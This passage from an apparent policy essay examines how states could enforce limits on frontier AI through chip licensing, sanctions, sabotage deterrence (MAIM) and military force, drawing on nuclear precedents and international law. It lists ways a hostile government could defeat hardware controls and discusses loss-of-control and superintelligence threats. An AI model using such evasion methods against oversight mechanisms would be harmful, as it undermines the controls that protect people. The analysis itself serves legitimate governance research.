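No government uses this system. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware mechanisms are not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the related technologies for checking how AI chips are used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic assessment of one version of the security processor, estimating that engineers could design and test it in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Without that addition, the millions of chips already in use would keep working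 without a licence.

Governments already have a related but much less powerful technology. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip is in. Customers can choose whether to use it. One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to servers in known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Such a check could expose smuggling but wouldn't stop the chip from working. Congress may make location checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which Nvidia opposes, Reuters reported.

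A hostile government would try to defeat a licensing system. *Part III*, a report by Aarne and Petrie (2025) on security processors of this kind, lists the main methods: corrupting the factory, tampering with chips in a secret data centre, and stockpiling chips that have no such processor. The authors suggest taking apart a random one in every thousand devices. If a factory had hidden 1,000 corrupted devices in its output, the chance of picking at least one would be

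1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

For 5,000 corrupted devices it would be more than 99%. The laboratory would still have to recognise the flaw, and a skilled saboteur would make it look like an ordinary defect.

Countries would also argue over the signing key, because whoever holds it can switch off other people's computers. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two security processors, one from each of two rival blocs, that locks if the processors disagree. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. These safeguards create opposite problems. Requiring both the United States and China to approve every renewal would let either shut down the other's laboratories, while requiring both to approve every shutdown would let each protect its own developers. The US–China council that Scher and colleagues proposed has this second weakness.

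### What sanctions have achieved against states

If a state protects or directs a dangerous developer, other countries may have to pressure the state itself. Economic sanctions are the usual way to do this, and researchers have argued for decades about how well they work.

The best-known study is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg. Its 2007 edition covers 204 episodes since the First World War. It scores each episode from one to four on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from one to four on how much the sanctions contributed. It then multiplies the two scores and counts nine or more as a success. By this measure, sanctions succeeded in 70 cases, or 34%. The rate was 51% when the goal was a modest policy change, 30% for other major policy changes and 21% for stopping a military adventure.

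Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thought this far too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he went through the 40 successes among 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five:

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force, or the threat of it, settled the dispute | 18 |
| The target never made the concession | 8 |
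| A trade dispute, not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Too unclear to judge | 3 |
| Genuine success | 5 |

Pape counted five successes in 115 cases of sanctions, or about 4%. Elliott replied that he expected sanctions to achieve a major goal alone, whereas governments usually combine them with diplomacy and military pressure. Much of the difference between his count and that of Hufbauer and his co-authors arises because they asked whether sanctions had helped, while Pape asked whether sanctions had been enough. A government that wants to stop a prohibited AI project but has ruled out force needs the answer to Pape's question.

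Both counts focus on sanctions that governments imposed, which may make sanctions look less effective than they are. A government that expects sanctions to hurt will often give in when threatened, so a large share of the imposed cases involve stubborn targets. To address this, Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi (2014) collected 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 in which a country threatened or imposed sanctions. The success rate in such data depends heavily on definitions, especially on whether a negotiated settlement counts as a success. Many of the cases are trade disputes, where the stakes are lower than in a dispute over a strategic technology.

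An earlier analysis of the project's data (Bapat, Morgan and others, 2013) tested which features were associated with success. High costs for the target and the involvement of an international institution were consistently associated with success, for both threatened and imposed sanctions. This doesn't show that either feature caused the success, and institutions may join in mainly when a case already looks promising. It still gives some support to basing sanctions on an international finding of non-compliance, like those considered earlier.

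### When the target is a company

A frontier developer has no army or tax revenue, and it can't appeal to national pride as easily as a government can. The demands on it, such as running safety tests or admitting an inspector, are usually limited, much like the modest policy changes for which Hufbauer and his co-authors found sanctions worked best. Sanctions rarely destroy a state, but a company can collapse in weeks if it loses a supplier it can't replace.

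An American supply ban nearly put ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, out of business. In 2017 ZTE accepted penalties of up to $1.2 billion for illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, but it then made false statements to American officials about disciplining the staff involved. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying it. ZTE depended on American chips, and on 9 May it announced that it had stopped its main operations. In June it agreed to pay another $1 billion, replace its board and senior managers, and accept compliance monitors chosen by the United States. The ban forced ZTE to accept almost everything the department wanted within two months, after the 2017 penalties had failed to make it honest with the department. But President Trump had said before the June agreement that he was working with Xi to get ZTE back into business, so the case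 also shows that a company's home government can bargain for lighter penalties.

Huawei held out for much longer than ZTE. The United States blacklisted it in May 2019 and later cut it off from foreign factories that used American technology to make its chips. Its revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold one of its phone brands. But Huawei was richer, had stockpiled parts and had the Chinese government's support. The sanctions hurt it badly and also gave it a reason to replace the products it could no longer buy. It is now Nvidia's main competitor in China.

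After the West imposed sanctions over Ukraine in 2014, sanctioned Russian firms did worse than similar firms that weren't sanctioned (Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema, *The Sword and the Shield*, 2020). But firms that the Russian government considered strategic did better than the other sanctioned firms, which suggests that the state was shielding them. A government that regards its leading AI developer as vital to national security would probably shield it too.

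Sanctions that close an AI developer may not stop its work. ZTE's factories would have stopped if the company had closed, but an AI developer's engineers can join another company and its model can run on someone else's machines. Officials would therefore also have to secure the model's weights.

Few governments have the tools that worked against ZTE. The United States could use similar ones against most foreign developers that rely on American chips, but hardly any other government could use them against OpenAI or Anthropic. Taiwan comes closest, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence.

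## Can non-military tools take the place of intervention?

Supply bans and sanctions put the most pressure on a developer that needs something from abroad and can't replace it. A government running a secret project on chips it already owns might hold out long enough to finish. Some researchers conclude that other countries must be ready to intervene, which means using coercion inside another state's territory without its consent. Intervention in this sense ranges from covert sabotage to air strikes.

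### When the draft agreement would allow force

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on inspections to catch secret violations, but inspectors can't stop a government that breaks the limits openly. Article XII therefore lets any member take "Protective Actions" against a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement. The member needs credible evidence that the target is breaching, or is about to breach, the agreement by working towards superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Protective Actions can include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware.

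They are meant as a last resort. Except in emergencies, members must try other approaches first, such as trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Article XII also sets limits on the action itself:

- It must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must minimise harm to civilians and essential services where practical.
- The attacker may not use it as a pretext for taking territory or resources, or for changing the target's government.
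- The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
- It must end once the coalition certifies that the work has ceased, the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed.
- The executive council reviews every action. If it finds one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can call for sanctions on the attacker.

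The emergency exception may cover most of the cases that matter, because a project close to success leaves no time for sanctions. The attacker judges its own evidence, and the draft doesn't require the council to approve the attack beforehand. Because the council works by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the review to a 15-member council that decides by majority, so a great power could lose the vote. The draft would also presume that any unauthorised training above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. This would make violations easier to prove, but a company that miscounted its computing power could expose its host country to attack.

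Arms-control treaties usually leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it because they think a clear threat deters better, and because a written clause can limit the use of force. They add that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. But their clause also bars members from retaliating against a Protective Action that meets the conditions, or imposing sanctions over it. A small country that joined would therefore be promising not to punish the United States for bombing a data centre in a neighbouring country if the attack met those conditions.

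### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage already restrains governments, even without an agreement. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to overpower every rival, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage a state's attempt to build it, and a government that expects this has less reason to try.

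Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from enforcing a safety rule because a state would sabotage a rival's project out of fear for its own security. A careful project that had passed every safety test would still be a target if it was about to give one country a decisive advantage, while rivals would have little reason to sabotage a reckless laboratory that was too far behind to threaten them. MAIM and safety enforcement overlap when rivals fear that a developer will lose control of its model.

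In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) see MAIM as a route to enforceable agreements. They argue that wary governments would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating. States that can already disable each other's projects would also have a reason to allow inspections.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates how likely such threats are to slow AI development. He takes the case of China reacting to an American project, and gives rough probabilities for three steps:

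1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. China then takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's guesses. He treats the steps as largely independent, although he notes that China will be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. If he is roughly right, the threat is more likely to fail than to work.

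### Would anyone know in time?

To sabotage a project at the right moment, a rival has to know how far it has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a project's progress is harder to observe than MAIM's supporters admit. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A model can also improve considerably after its main training, and a foreign intelligence service has to judge all this from a distance.

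Rivals also need a red line, the point at which they would act. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. Abecassis thinks this leaves too little time to act, since some researchers expect such systems to improve very quickly. Developers are also automating their research gradually, so each step may look too minor to justify an attack.

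Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that a vague red line can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But a company might cross a vague line on automated research without realising it, whereas a government knows when it is attacking a power grid.

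A safety rule can draw the line at something easier to observe. MIRI's essay recommends drawing it where advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres, well before anyone has built a dangerous model. The draft agreement similarly limits training runs and unmonitored clusters of chips. Such a line would also catch harmless projects. A government might reasonably fine a company for crossing it, but bombing a data centre on the same evidence would be much harder to defend.

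### Would sabotage stop the work?

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are easy to disrupt. Data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and only a few companies can supply the best hardware. Guarding against disruption would take a lot of time and effort, which would make it harder for a developer to compete.

Abecassis expects sabotage only to delay developers, because they can restart from an earlier copy of a model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games he knows of, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects but both kept advancing, though he accepts that the sample is small. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation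 RAND, argues that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues have also questioned whether the threat of having its project destroyed gives a government any reason to stop. The government would lose much the same thing by giving up the project as by carrying on and having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try. The attacker could threaten something worse, such as strikes on targets unrelated to AI, but MIRI warns in its essay that this would make a wider war more likely.

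Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. It can push a rival towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection. If the rival responds by fortifying its data centres and refusing to negotiate, other states learn something about its intentions. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but MAIM is less useful for enforcing a ban on a training run. If sabotage only delays the run by six months, the ban still fails unless governments use that time to negotiate or get inspectors in.

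### What nuclear weapons change

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear stand-off, using a simple model. A state considers a surprise attack on a rival's nuclear arsenal. With probability π the attack destroys the arsenal and the state wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise it suffers retaliation costing *D*. The attempt itself costs *I*. Attacking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

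*V** = (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π

Suppose an attacker loses 1 by attacking and another 100 to retaliation if the attack fails. If the attack has a 90% chance of success, the prize must be worth more than about 12 to justify it. At a 10% chance, the prize must be worth more than 910. Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines to keep the chance of a successful attack low, so that each side is safer waiting than attacking.

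The paper argues that waiting gives no such safety in an AI race. The winner would dominate the loser so completely that the loser couldn't retaliate. If the winner lost control of its AI, both would be ruined. A country that believes it is losing therefore has a reason to attack early. But bombing the leader's data centres would leave its nuclear weapons intact, so the attacker would still have to fear retaliation.

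*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that countries afraid of American dominance might accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says it is unclear how a government would interpret an attack on its AI infrastructure, particularly if its armed forces relied on the same machines. Mazarr fears "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's research for signs that it must strike.

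Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself, and that MAIM would reduce them through talks, clearer warnings and sabotage that starts small. They have a point, because a frightened government might attack even without such a doctrine. But governments can hold talks and give clearer warnings without threatening to attack.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so neither side would face a single moment when it must act or lose. He also wants the United States to hide, disperse and protect parts of its AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour resilience over limits on the pace of AI.

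Resilience might well make war less likely, but a country that followed Mazarr's advice to disperse or hide its chips would be harder to inspect. An agreement would have to keep data centres visible and protect them from attack in some other way, perhaps with air defences.

### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans "the threat or use of force" against another state. The two exceptions are action that the Security Council authorises and, under Article 51, self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

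Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and allow self-defence only once an attack has begun. Many others also allow it when an attack is imminent. They rely on the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces crossed into New York State and destroyed a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later argued that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

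Preventive force targets a danger that is not yet imminent, such as a weapon that a rival may finish next year. Most lawyers reject it because almost any government could use it to justify attacking almost any rival, and nobody could check whether the feared attack would have come. In 2004 a high-level UN panel accepted that a state could act against an imminent attack, but said a state facing a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council.

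Article XII cites Article 51 and argues that AI develops so fast that self-defence may have to come early. The best legal support for this is a list of factors that Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published in 2012. One factor in judging imminence is whether there will be another chance to act effectively. The British government adopted the list in 2017, but Bethlehem wrote it for attacks by armed groups such as terrorists. The list helps decide how soon a state may respond to an attack that someone is planning, and a company training a model isn't planning one, even if its model might later escape and kill people.

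Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war, and they expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger. But the UN Charter currently requires an armed attack for self-defense, and building a powerful technology isn't one. The threat that MAIM relies on is also a legal problem, because the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. Sabotage that falls short of force would not breach Article 2(4), though it could still violate the target's sovereignty.

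A treaty clause couldn't make an attack on a non-member lawful. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it, and it is void if it conflicts with a fundamental rule such as the ban on aggression. The UN Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. An attacked non-member could defend itself under Article 51 of the Charter and ask its allies to help. Article XII of the agreement would also apply to a state that had left, but that state could argue that its consent ended when it left. The companion treaty was written by people who concede that they are "not well-versed in international law".

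A state can consent to force on its own territory, so the clause might have more effect between members. But lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government objects when force is used. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey "take action" to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey relied on the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still dispute whether it allowed force.

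The Security Council could authorise force against a non-member, provided none of the five permanent members used its veto. An agreement led by the United States and China would already have the support of two of them. Article XII would be better if it required an attempt to get this authorisation whenever there was time, instead of listing it as one option among several.

### What bombing did to nuclear programmes

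On 7 June 1981, Israel destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor before it had started operating. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. For years many people considered it a clear success, because Iraq never got a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack had prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route to a weapon, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build one.

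The 1991 Gulf War interrupted Iraq's nuclear programme, and UN inspectors then dismantled what remained while sanctions continued. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing the inspectors, who had left just before and didn't return for four years. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and not restarted it. Sanctions and inspections had therefore kept it closed for 12 years, though it had taken a war to get the inspectors in.

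Israel's 2007 attack on Syria is a better example of a raid that worked. It destroyed a suspected reactor, and Syria isn't known to have rebuilt it. The project apparently depended on one building and on help from North Korea.

In a 2010 statistical study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so if they had already fought the target, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies. Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that fear of retaliation deterred attackers. In a 2011 article, they found that some attacks delayed the target's nuclear programme and others achieved little. There have been too few attacks to calculate a precise success rate, and many took place during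 wars that also affected the programmes in other ways.

Iran has faced almost every kind of pressure. Stuxnet disabled about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Western sanctions in 2012 roughly halved its oil exports, and in 2015 it agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and give up nearly all its enriched uranium. The American government estimated that the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to at least a year. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

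By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities that month, and the United States joined in nine days later. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with inspectors, who by the end of the year still hadn't been able to verify what had happened to the enriched uranium. The strikes destroyed a lot of equipment, but they left governments knowing less about the most dangerous material. They also didn't settle the dispute, and the United States and Iran were at war in March 2026.

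The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran achieved a delay comparable to the one the Pentagon claimed for the bombing, and it kept inspectors in the country. Critics say that several of its limits would have expired after 10 or 15 years, and that Iran might not have signed without fear of an attack. Nobody can rule out the second point, because American and Israeli leaders had openly discussed an attack for years.

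North Korea is the clearest failure of sanctions. In 1994, after the United States had considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and new reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and later banned most of its main exports. Recorded exports fell by about 86% in 2018, according to South Korea's trade agency, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads. Force was hardly a better option, because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul long before the country had a bomb.

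These cases may make sanctions look worse than they are. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions had stopped vulnerable states from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Only isolated governments with little to lose went ahead, and sanctions then failed against them. South Korea was vulnerable because it depended on American protection and reactor finance, and in 1976 it cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium.

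It is easier to deprive an AI project of essential equipment than a nuclear programme, because Iran could make its own centrifuges while few countries can make advanced chips. But a finished model is much harder to destroy than a reactor, because copies may exist elsewhere.

### When does force arrive sooner?

An enforcer needs time to discover a prohibited project (*D*) and time for its response to work (*T*). It can stop the project only if the two together are shorter than the breakout time (*B*), which for AI means the time between the project's start and its success:

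*D* + *T* < *B*

Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to finish and foreign intelligence finds it after six. Sanctions that take two years to work would be too late, but a strike after a month of preparation might be in time. If intelligence took 13 months to find the project, both would be too late. If the project needed four years because chips were scarce, sanctions would have time to work.

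Force therefore has an advantage only when the project is quick, but not so quick that it finishes before anyone discovers it. Better intelligence shortens *D* and helps every kind of enforcement. Chip controls lengthen *B*, and orders to cloud companies can have a very short *T*. These measures leave fewer cases where anyone would need to consider a strike, but they can't eliminate them all.

| Case | Main non-military tools | Do they suffice? | What could force add? |
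|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm in a cooperative state | Court orders, police, power cuts | Yes | Nothing |
| Private firm in an unwilling state that imports its chips | Chip bans, cloud cut-offs, sanctions | Usually, if they come before the state builds a stockpile | Perhaps a delay |
| State project with its own chips and a short breakout time | Limits and inspections agreed beforehand | No, once the project has started | Very little if the state has nuclear weapons |

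When the developer is a private firm in a cooperative state, the government can send police into the building and have the power cut off, so no other country needs to attack. Foreign governments can help most by handing over evidence quickly. If the firm has already sent the model's weights abroad, the home government needs help from the country that received them.

**A private firm in an unwilling state that imports its chips.** The result depends mainly on how many chips are already there. With 1,000 H100s running at half their maximum speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would take more than six years. With 50,000 it would take 47 days:

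10²⁶ ÷ (50,000 × 4.95 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) ≈ 4.0 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 47 days

A chip ban would be enough in the first situation. It wouldn't help in the second unless the firm had rented its chips from a company that would switch them off. Threatening a ban before the project starts should also work well, as American pressure did with South Korea. The firm's government would have to weigh one company's project against the whole country's access to chips.

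The case for keeping force available is strongest when such a state has already stockpiled chips. It may have no nuclear weapons and only one or two large data centres, and the Security Council might agree to act if no permanent member protected the state. But other governments would have only weeks to find the project, confirm what it was doing and get a vote. After a strike, they would still need inspections and a chip ban, or the state could start again in secret, as Iraq did after 1981.

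Non-military tools don't suffice against a state project that has its own chips and a short breakout time. Sanctions would be too slow, and the state could give the project whatever money and power it needed. But force isn't a dependable substitute. The countries most likely to be in this position are the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. A strike on either might start a war and still leave enough chips to finish the work.

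Governments would have to make such a project harder to start. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option that they left out of their draft, in which the United States and China install switches in each other's large chip clusters so that either could permanently shut off the other's. The switches would act as quickly as a strike without killing anyone, but both countries would have to accept them in advance, and each would worry that the other might use them in an unrelated dispute.

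The drafters also considered having governments decommission the existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give sanctions time to work. The draft instead keeps the chips under supervision so that people can go on using today's AI. This makes the breakout time much shorter, which is partly why the drafters think they need Article XII.
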